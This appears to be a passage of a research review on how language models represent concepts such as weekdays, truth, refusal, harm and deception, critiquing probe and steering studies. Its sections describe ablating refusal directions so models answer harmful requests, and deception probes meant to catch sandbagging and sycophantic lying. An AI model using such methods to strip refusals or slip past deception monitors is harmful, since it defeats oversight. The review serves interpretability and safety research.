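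Representing syntax as distances between words takes several dimensions. Hewitt and Manning reported in 2019 that the tree of grammatical links in a sentence can be read from a multi-dimensional subspace of the words' activations. They looked for a subspace in which the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. The verb and any two dependents then form a triangle with squared side lengths of 1, 1 and 2, which by Pythagoras' theorem has a right angle at the verb. The lines from the verb to its three dependents must therefore all be perpendicular to one another, which requires three dimensions.

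The days of the week are the standard example of a concept that cannot be split into single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible in the first way and breeds of dog in the second. A circle is not reducible in either way, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no choice of axes gives coordinates that are never active together.

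Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that had similar directions and checking the shape each group traced out. The days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used the circles to do sums with days and months. Engels and colleagues count these circles as linear, though not one-dimensional.

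In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged the idea that the circle of weekdays is a continuous scale in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. They moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. They then looked for something that might occupy the gaps.

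Time of day did not fill the gaps between days on the circle, even though late on Monday is close to Tuesday. 99.8 percent of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times shifted a day by at most 6 degrees, about as far as a phrase such as "very rainy" did. Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words mostly moved all seven days together without rotating the circle.

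Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The representation still needs two dimensions, because seven points on a circle span a plane. But their conclusion undermines the assumption that every point on a shape fitted through activations has a meaning in the model. They acknowledge that the step pattern arises partly because each day's name is a single token, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete. Colour, which varies continuously, would be a harder test of the discrete interpretation.

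### Truth and negation

Truth may occupy two dimensions because of how models represent negation. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that truth probes failed on negated statements, which cast doubt on whether the probes had found truth. Bürger and colleagues responded in 2024 that truth has two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated. Along the other, the difference between true and false reverses when statements are negated.

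The second direction could produce the failure as follows. Suppose for simplicity that the first direction, g, is perpendicular to the second, p. True and false affirmative statements then sit at g + p and −g − p, while true and false negated ones sit at g − p and −g + p. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction g + p, so it gives true negated statements a score of |g|² − |p|² and false ones the negative of that score. The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than p, performs at chance if they are equally long, and ranks false statements above true ones if p is longer.

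This would explain the reversal Poulis and colleagues found between early and middle layers, if p is longer than g in the early layers and shorter in the middle ones. The remedy is to train on a dataset balanced between both polarities, which cancels p and leaves g.

The second dimension may not be specific to truth. GPT-2 small's sentiment scores change sign in a similar way, which suggests that a sentiment probe trained only on affirmative phrases could fail in the same way. A direct test would fit g and p for sentiment and compare their lengths with those for truth in the same model.

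Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found more than two dimensions for truth using a different method. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then used an optimiser to search for a concept cone built from perpendicular directions. Adding any direction in the cone should turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one, with little change to unrelated answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched, averaged over directions sampled from each cone.

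| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models support cones of at least five dimensions, the most that Yu and colleagues tried. The count depends on the search. Qwen2.5-3B scored low with a two-dimensional cone but fairly well with a four-dimensional one. Every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones, so a fairly good two-dimensional cone should exist too, and the optimiser probably missed it.

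These cones may also not represent truth. The search favored any direction that made "Yes" more likely when added and less likely when removed, and a direction for agreeing would do that just as well as a direction for truth. Asking "Is this statement false?" would separate the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

### Refusal: one direction or a cone

Refusal was initially the clearest case of a one-dimensional safety-relevant concept. In the 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, ablating the difference-of-means direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that models use the direction, but weak evidence that refusal has only one dimension, for the same reason that RLACE cannot determine how many dimensions correctness has.

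The refusal direction found by averaging evidently also includes something that matters for answering factual questions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that ablating it lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models they checked, for example from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating a refusal direction found by optimisation lowered that model's score only to 56.7.

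Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. With each added dimension, more of the directions sampled from the cone had little effect on refusal, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the cones became much less reliable beyond four dimensions. The researchers suggest that larger models support larger cones because their activations have more dimensions, which leaves room for more perpendicular directions that all affect refusal.

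Suppose a model has only one refusal direction, w, and its later layers respond only to how far an activation lies along w. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w. Every positive combination of them then has a cosine of at least 0.45 with w, so adding any of them pushes the activation towards refusal. A search that tests directions only by adding them would therefore find a five-dimensional cone for a one-dimensional concept, whether or not that concept is safety-relevant.

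Ablation is a harder test because, in the same example, removing one of the five directions takes away only a fifth of a shift along w. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found also passed an ablation test, so the example cannot fully explain them. But even perpendicular directions can interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also moved less along a second refusal direction perpendicular to the first.

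They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this criterion. Each new one had a weaker effect than the last, but still a much stronger effect than a random direction, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects of several directions added up. These results are the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. The weekday result raises the question of whether the model ever uses these directions on its own. Input text can affect at least one of them, which is expressed when the model reads harmful requests and can be weakened by specially optimised inputs.

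The number of dimensions means something different for a five-dimensional refusal cone than for a two-dimensional weekday circle. The circle has two dimensions because it takes two numbers to specify a day. Every direction in the cone has the same effect, and the number of dimensions is the number of separate ways to produce that effect. Comparing the two numbers therefore cannot show that refusal is more complex than the days of the week.

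A fair comparison would fit cones to an ordinary behaviour, such as answering in French or writing formally. Wollschläger and colleagues studied only refusal, but they say their method extends to other concepts by changing the optimisation target. If answering in French also supported a five-dimensional cone in the same model, large cones would be a general property of high-dimensional activations, whereas finding only one dimension would be evidence that refusal is different.

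### Harm, refusal and the kinds of harm

Part of the extra structure in refusal comes from mixing two concepts, the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues separated them in 2025 by reading activations at different tokens. According to *HARC*, they used the same harmful and harmless prompts to find a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens between the request and the reply.

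In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12. *HARC* adds a second pair of these directions, measured while the model writes its response. At layer 12, all four lie close to a single line. By layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still resemble each other, as do the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular. The same structure appeared in five model families. Counting dimensions would therefore give one in the middle of the network and two near the end.

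In the first pair, the change of token could account for some of the angle between the two directions, because both come from the same prompts with the same labels. The second pair makes this less likely, because it compares different kinds of response at the same tokens. Measuring the direction for an ordinary concept, such as the language of the request, at the same two prompt tokens would show how much a direction turns from the change of position alone.

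Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. They calculated the effective rank of the 55 weight vectors, which is the smallest number of dimensions that holds 95 percent of their combined squared length. The effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. If all the vectors were equally long and equally similar, any two would need a cosine of about 0.95 to produce this result, so the 55 probes are nearly identical.

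Harm seems to occupy more than one dimension, even though the original probes pointed mostly the same way. Shah and colleagues repeated the first step of INLP by deleting each probe's direction and training a new probe, and the new probes were also highly accurate. The new probes pointed mostly the same way as one another too, with one dimension holding at least 84 percent of their squared length in every layer.

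The design of the experiment could explain both results more simply. Each probe contrasted ten harmful prompts of one kind with the same ten harmless prompts. Anything peculiar to the harmless prompts, such as their length or format, would help all 55 probes equally and make their weight vectors more similar. Several other results support this explanation. Words such as "say", "top" and "stopped" were among the strongest triggers for the employment scam probe. Average accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on other datasets. Deleting the whole harm subspace hardly changed the share of safe responses to harmful prompts, which went from 89 to 91 percent.

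Shah and colleagues did not train probes for 55 harmless topics against the same ten prompts. If the weight vectors of such probes also had an effective rank of 1, the low rank would be a result of the comparison prompts rather than of harmfulness.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with safety

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. These refusals are a good ordinary control because the behaviour is similar but the safety content is missing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used them in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which has the closest thing to a matched comparison in this area. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six categories concerned safety, content policy or professional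 advice. Two covered requests beyond the model's abilities, including requests that treat it as a person, and two covered incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last covered harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse.

In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories have distinct directions. If 11 vectors of equal length had a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, their effective rank would be 10 by the measure Shah and colleagues used, compared with 1 for the 55 kinds of harm.

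Cosines of this size are hard to interpret, however. For all the categories except wrongly refused prompts, the researchers calculated the direction by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless average then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Three unrelated topics could give the same figure, so a cosine of 0.5 does not show whether two refusal categories share a mechanism. The grouping of the directions is more informative. The safety and policy categories resembled one another more than they resembled the categories for incomplete or unsupported requests.

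The steering results were much simpler. Joad and colleagues built a test set in which the unmodified models refused exactly half of the prompts they should refuse and half of the harmless ones. The table shows both refusal rates after steering along six of the directions. The first rate is for the prompts the models should refuse.

| Direction taken from | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B-Chat |
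|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Hate speech | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.47 |

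Nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless prompts. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a moderate effect in Llama and essentially none in Qwen. The ordinary refusal directions worked about as well as the safety ones. Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because any two directions look identical at a strength where both push refusal to 100 percent. At weaker strengths, Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, though the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually.

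The way the models refused did change with the direction. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it is an AI, while those from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect in Gemma-2-9B. They found that the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the system prompt were about 75 degrees apart. When they added the direction for harmful requests to the system-prompt questions, the model still refused, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same strength.

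Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to only ten prompts per category, so the exact angle means little. The change in vocabulary is stronger evidence because it appeared in all ten test prompts. It suggests that some of the extra dimensions of refusal represent ordinary content, such as the topic of the request and the style of the reply.

An SAE analysis by Joad and colleagues supports this reading. They found a small core of sparse features active across many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features tied to particular subjects or phrasings, such as legal disclaimers. Different refusal directions could then combine the same core with different features from the tail, which would explain why steering along any of them has much the same effect.

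The ablation results are less clear. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the general safety direction caused safety refusals to collapse, while the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the non-safety prompts. If so, non-safety refusals depend partly on the safety direction and partly on something else. But when they ablated the same direction on a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused, only 2 percent of refusals became answers in Gemma, 13 percent in Qwen and 14 percent in Llama. Pooling the categories might explain some of the gap, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals.

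In the pooled test, one direction averaged over all 11 categories had a far larger effect, changing 70 to 87 percent of refusals, so refusals for different reasons have much in common. But as with RLACE, this result does not show that refusal is one-dimensional, because combining 11 categories under one label guarantees that their average differs from the harmless average along a single line.

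## How well probes carry over to new data

Several research groups have found that deception probes fail on data that differs from their training data. These failures suggest something unusual about deception only if probes for ordinary concepts generalize better under comparable changes in data.

### Ordinary probes on shifted data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes for each on Gemma-2-9B. Most tasks concern ordinary concepts, such as whether a headline made the front page, which sport an athlete plays, or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The researchers compared dense probes, which use the whole activation, with sparse probes, which use a few SAE features.

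They then tested probes on shifted data for eight tasks, all involving ordinary concepts. They changed the language of the text in three tasks, and altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three. The last two used deliberately extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and inference. Sparse probes often lost more accuracy than dense ones.

Performance can fall sharply on new data even for a concept as plain as "living room". One sparse feature detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Another feature in the same probe, labelled as responding to technical vocabulary, fell from 0.92 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

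Most of the drop in AUROC on shifted data came from features that matched the concept but covered too little of it, not from irrelevant features like the one above. In two of the tasks, removing the features that seemed unrelated to the concept raised the AUROC on that data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

Ordinary datasets also had confounds. A feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. A feature tied to text length sorted news articles by topic almost perfectly. Some labels were also unreliable. When three language models relabeled 1,000 sentences from a well-known grammar dataset, their majority vote differed from a quarter of the original labels.

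A probe's failure on new data is therefore weak evidence that its concept is unusual. But this baseline covers only eight tasks on one model, and most of them involve names, set phrases or grammar, which are far less abstract than deception. Sentiment is closer to deception in abstractness, and Tigges and colleagues' sentiment directions carried over fairly well from template film reviews to web text.

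### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive transfer tests for truth and honesty in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). They also built two datasets in which an honest statement can be false or a dishonest one true.

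The first of these concerns sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest answer to the same question, given after the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

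In the second dataset, called expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies and false statements as honest.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | the same dataset | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
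| Sycophantic lying | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | the five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | each domain | about as good as the best single-domain probe |

The high transfer among the truth types may somewhat overstate how well the probes generalize. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe that gave the best transfer among these same datasets. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the false statements for four of the five types from the same instructions, which included adding "not" or "no" to a true statement. A probe that partly detects negation would therefore transfer between types. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain spurious features. A text-only classifier, like the ones Garg used, would show how much of the transfer comes from wording.

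The failure on sycophantic lying is harder to dismiss. The truth probes still missed the sycophantic answers when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which ensured that those answers were false. The format may be one reason, since the probes were trained on short factual statements and then had to judge a choice of letter on a difficult science question. Testing them on right and wrong answers to the same questions, without any expert's opinion, would separate the effect of sycophancy from the effect of the format.

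The result of 0.28 largely follows from the labels. True statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted dataset, so anything the probe learns there about literal truth predicts the wrong label on ordinary facts. The result in the other direction is more interesting, because truth probes that still tracked literal truth under the dishonesty prompt would have scored close to 0 on these reversed labels. They scored about 0.55, so the prompt seems to have weakened or moved the signal they used. Poulis and colleagues saw truth directions move under much milder instructions.

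The joint probe has to score true statements as honest without the dishonesty prompt and as lies with it. A weighted sum of one coordinate for truth and one for the prompt cannot do this, because making a statement true would have to raise the score in one case and lower it in the other. The activations must therefore contain something more. The model may represent whether a statement fits what the user expects. Or it may represent truth along one direction with the prompt and another without it. The joint probe would then be two detectors combined, adding the direction used without the prompt and subtracting the one used with it.

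### Why the plain cosine misleads

Ying and colleagues wanted to predict transfer from the geometry of the probes. The obvious measure is the cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors, but its R² for transfer was only 0.56. For most pairs of domains it was close to zero, even for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was nearly perfect. A different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, reached an R² of 0.98. For weight vectors a and b it is

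cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, the formula would reduce to the plain cosine.

A two-coordinate example shows how far the plain cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can differ. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which is close to opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998, because both probes give the first coordinate the same weight and the second varies so little. Real activations also vary much more in some dimensions than in others. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions effectively carried the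 variation. The thousands of others can add noise to a probe's weights with little effect on its scores.

The quantity aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between those scores. This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. A probe trained on the test domain ranks the test examples almost perfectly, so its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels, and any other probe whose scores correlate with them will also rank the examples well. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore measures nearly the same thing as transfer, and it can't predict performance on a new kind of lie until someone has labelled examples of it.

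Two probes can be almost perpendicular by the plain cosine and still work on each other's tasks, so a small cosine does not establish that two representations are separate. This matters for a 2025 result that Ying and colleagues cite from Azizian and colleagues, who found truth directions for different tasks to be almost perpendicular and took this as evidence of separate representations. The angles that Joad and colleagues measured between categories of refusal need the same caution. The problem is not specific to truth, because it depends only on how unevenly activations vary. In simulations with artificial data and no concept at all, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer with an R² of at least 0.95, while the R² for the plain cosine fell as low as 0.01.

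### What post-training does to sycophancy

Ying and colleagues repeated some of the tests on base models, which have not gone through post-training. Probes trained on the definitional, logical, empirical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base version and 0.59 in the chat version. The questions have the same format in both versions, so format alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores in the chat versions.

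The effect is less certain in the Qwen2.5 models, where it appeared only when the researchers used much stronger regularisation, which penalises large probe weights. If a difference between two models depends on how the probe was fitted, it may reflect which of several workable directions the fitting method finds.

These tests bear on whether post-training sets safety-relevant concepts apart. In the chat model, probes trained on one type of truth still worked well on the others, but the representation of sycophantic lying had moved away from them. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models, but a probe's poor transfer does not show what causes the model to give in to a user. They also did not check whether post-training drives ordinary concepts apart. If probes for politeness carried over from letters to chat messages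 better in base models than in chat models, the change would not be specific to honesty.

### Deception probes in new scenarios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe. They told a model to be either honest or dishonest, had it state simple facts, and trained logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. It also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

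A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 can still miss many lies. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 percent of honest answers catches about 56 percent of deceptive ones. With an AUROC of 0.999, it would catch about 98 percent.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* applied the same method to a different model, Gemma-2-9B, and to ten datasets. Some came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Others came from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. The researchers cut the last five tokens from each statement, so the probes had to rely on the effect of the system prompt rather than on how the statement ended.

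The default prompts ask the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers also wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. The table compares the default probe with the specialised probe that did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Default probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
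| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A single universal probe, chosen for its average performance, scored 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the default, compared with 0.108 for the specialised probes. The gain for the specialised probes is probably too high, because the researchers picked the probe for each dataset after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. The universal probe's gain may be too low, because they picked it using small samples from three datasets, including Convincing Game, where the default probe was already almost perfect and the candidates differed little.

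Two checks suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a random choice. The researchers also generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 cases, but ranked among the top three probes in only eight. Many of the specialised probes gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 or more, so the 16 labels don't correspond to 16 separate representations.

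On the known facts from MASK, the default probe tended to score truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe flags its truthful answer as deceptive. The role called for a lie, so the probe may have been responding to the conflict between the answer and the role. The specialised probe for outright lies classified this example correctly.

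Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In nearly every scenario, Gemma evidently represents honest and deceptive answers differently in some way that a linear probe can use, but the probes fail to transfer between scenarios. The researchers did not test an ordinary concept across ten such varied settings, so whether one would fare better is unknown.

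How well a probe carries over depends as much on what changes between the training and test data as on how much changes. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reported that a deception probe trained on lies about geography scored an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history, and that a second probe, trained on English lies, scored 1.0 in four other languages. Taken at face value, the second result means that deception carries over between languages better than the sparse feature for "living room" does. But in the test across topics, all the lies came from the same role-play prompt and all the honest answers came from short direct questions. Only the topic of the lies changed, which made the test easy, and Nyoma notes that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

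### Choosing which components a probe can use

If a probe fails because it relies on the wrong part of the activation, restricting what it can use might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their probe, trained on role-play deception, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

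They then ran PCA on the role-play activations and kept the first 100 components. They added these components to the probe one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained directly on those datasets.

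Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but the evidence is weaker because their search uses labels from the new dataset. Even if role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half the components would by chance have a weight with the right sign for sandbagging, and the search could pick out the useful ones. A simple control would be to run the same search on a probe for an ordinary concept, such as sentiment. If that probe also reached 0.83 on sandbagging, we would learn little about deception from the components.

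Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They showed a language model the role-play texts at either extreme of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast should generalise. Using only the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, without any labels from it. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The components that the original role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation. So, at least for insider trading, the role-play data contained a more general signal that ordinary training did not isolate.

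### Harm probes and the style of a request

Probes for harmful requests show even larger drops. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same sources but fell by 4 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other collections. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

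| Harmful prompts used for training | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Larger models did no better. With the second training set, the 70-billion-parameter Llama recognised less than 1 percent of the harmful prompts in either new collection.

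These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC, because each new collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts and the classifier's threshold comes from the old data. If new harmful prompts all scored 0.4 and new harmless ones all scored 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5, accuracy on the harmful prompts would be zero even though the AUROC would be a perfect 1. Some of the collapse could come from a misplaced threshold, and moving the threshold would fix that part. Shah and colleagues' harm probes also lost accuracy on new datasets, but much less.

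Wang and colleagues also tested what the probes had learned. A simple text classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the original data, so scoring well did not require any understanding of harm. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled most of these harmless prompts as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8 to 37 percent.

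After GPT-4o paraphrased some of these harmless versions so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. Individual words also affected the classifiers, which raised false alarms on 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

The training data explain much of this. The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general collections of instructions and questions, so style and harm were correlated and the classifier didn't need to distinguish them. Replacing the linear classifier with a small nonlinear network made little difference, and so did post-training. On AdvBench, the base and chat versions of three models scored within 5 percentage points of each other, so the changes that Ying and colleagues report for sycophancy don't seem to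 extend to harm.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were at least 96.5 percent correct. The models can therefore judge harm, though perhaps they work out the answer only when asked. Probing the activations after the question would test this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more optimistic about harm probes. They were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful intent, and they expect such probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. They had first used sparse features to find spurious correlations in their data, which they note the probes might otherwise have relied on.

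Wang and colleagues did not include an ordinary concept for comparison. A topic classifier trained on cookery questions from one website and general questions from another could also learn the style of each website instead of the topic.

### One concept or many

These failures may mean that models have no single representation of deception, only separate ones for bluffing, flattery, role-play and so on. Or models may have a general deception direction that probes trained on narrow data don't find. Ying and colleagues argue that both explanations are partly true, and that models have directions of every degree of generality.

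The success of joint training is some evidence for a general direction, but a joint probe could also succeed without one. If a model had a separate direction for each of ten kinds of lie, all perpendicular to one another, a probe along their sum would detect every kind, with some extra noise, even though the model represented nothing that the ten have in common. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. In that case the joint probe would miss an eleventh kind of lie, which a truly general direction would catch. Leaving whole categories of deception out of the training data is therefore a much better test than including them all. Some evidence of this sort exists for the truth of statements. Ying and colleagues cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues, in which truth probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on more than 40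 varied datasets transferred robustly.

The erasure experiments suggest a more fragmented representation of truth. Ying and colleagues used INLP to remove the directions that worked across all domains, then those that worked across several. Most of the probes they then trained on a single domain were still accurate there but close to chance elsewhere. What remained may be partly signal that INLP missed and partly quirks of the individual datasets. They also used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time. Probes for the other types stayed accurate on their own data, but now transferred to only some domains and failed completely on others.

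To summarise these patterns, they assumed that each possible group of domains might share its own set of directions, and estimated how large each set would have to be to reproduce the transfer scores before and after erasure. The largest sets belonged to groups of three to six domains. The fit penalised the total size of all the sets, which favours widely shared sets because each accounts for many scores at once. The penalty therefore does not explain why the set shared by every domain was not the largest, but it may help explain why the single-domain sets were small.

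Steering results give a little more support to the view that the representation is split across domains. In Llama-8B, moving activations along most of the domain-specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 percent on average, while moving them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7 percent. These effects are small, and the test used factual questions, which suit the factual directions. Yoo and Skapars' searches also found mostly different components for different datasets, with only five selected for more than one.

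Poor training data seem enough to explain why harm probes fail on new data, because the models judge harmful requests well when asked and the probes visibly followed style. Several kinds of statement probably share a truth direction. Sycophantic lying in chat models is the best candidate for a separate representation, and it is the case where a test with the same question format but no social pressure would be most useful.

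Ordinary concepts could easily be just as fragmented. Ying and colleagues suggest that sentiment may also have directions of varying generality, and their erasure methods would apply to it unchanged. A film review, a sarcastic message and a letter of condolence express negative feeling in very different ways. If a sentiment probe trained on film reviews failed on the other two, and training on all three together fixed it, then the fragmentation found for truth would be common to abstract concepts rather than specific to safety-relevant ones.

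## How role and conversation change the representation

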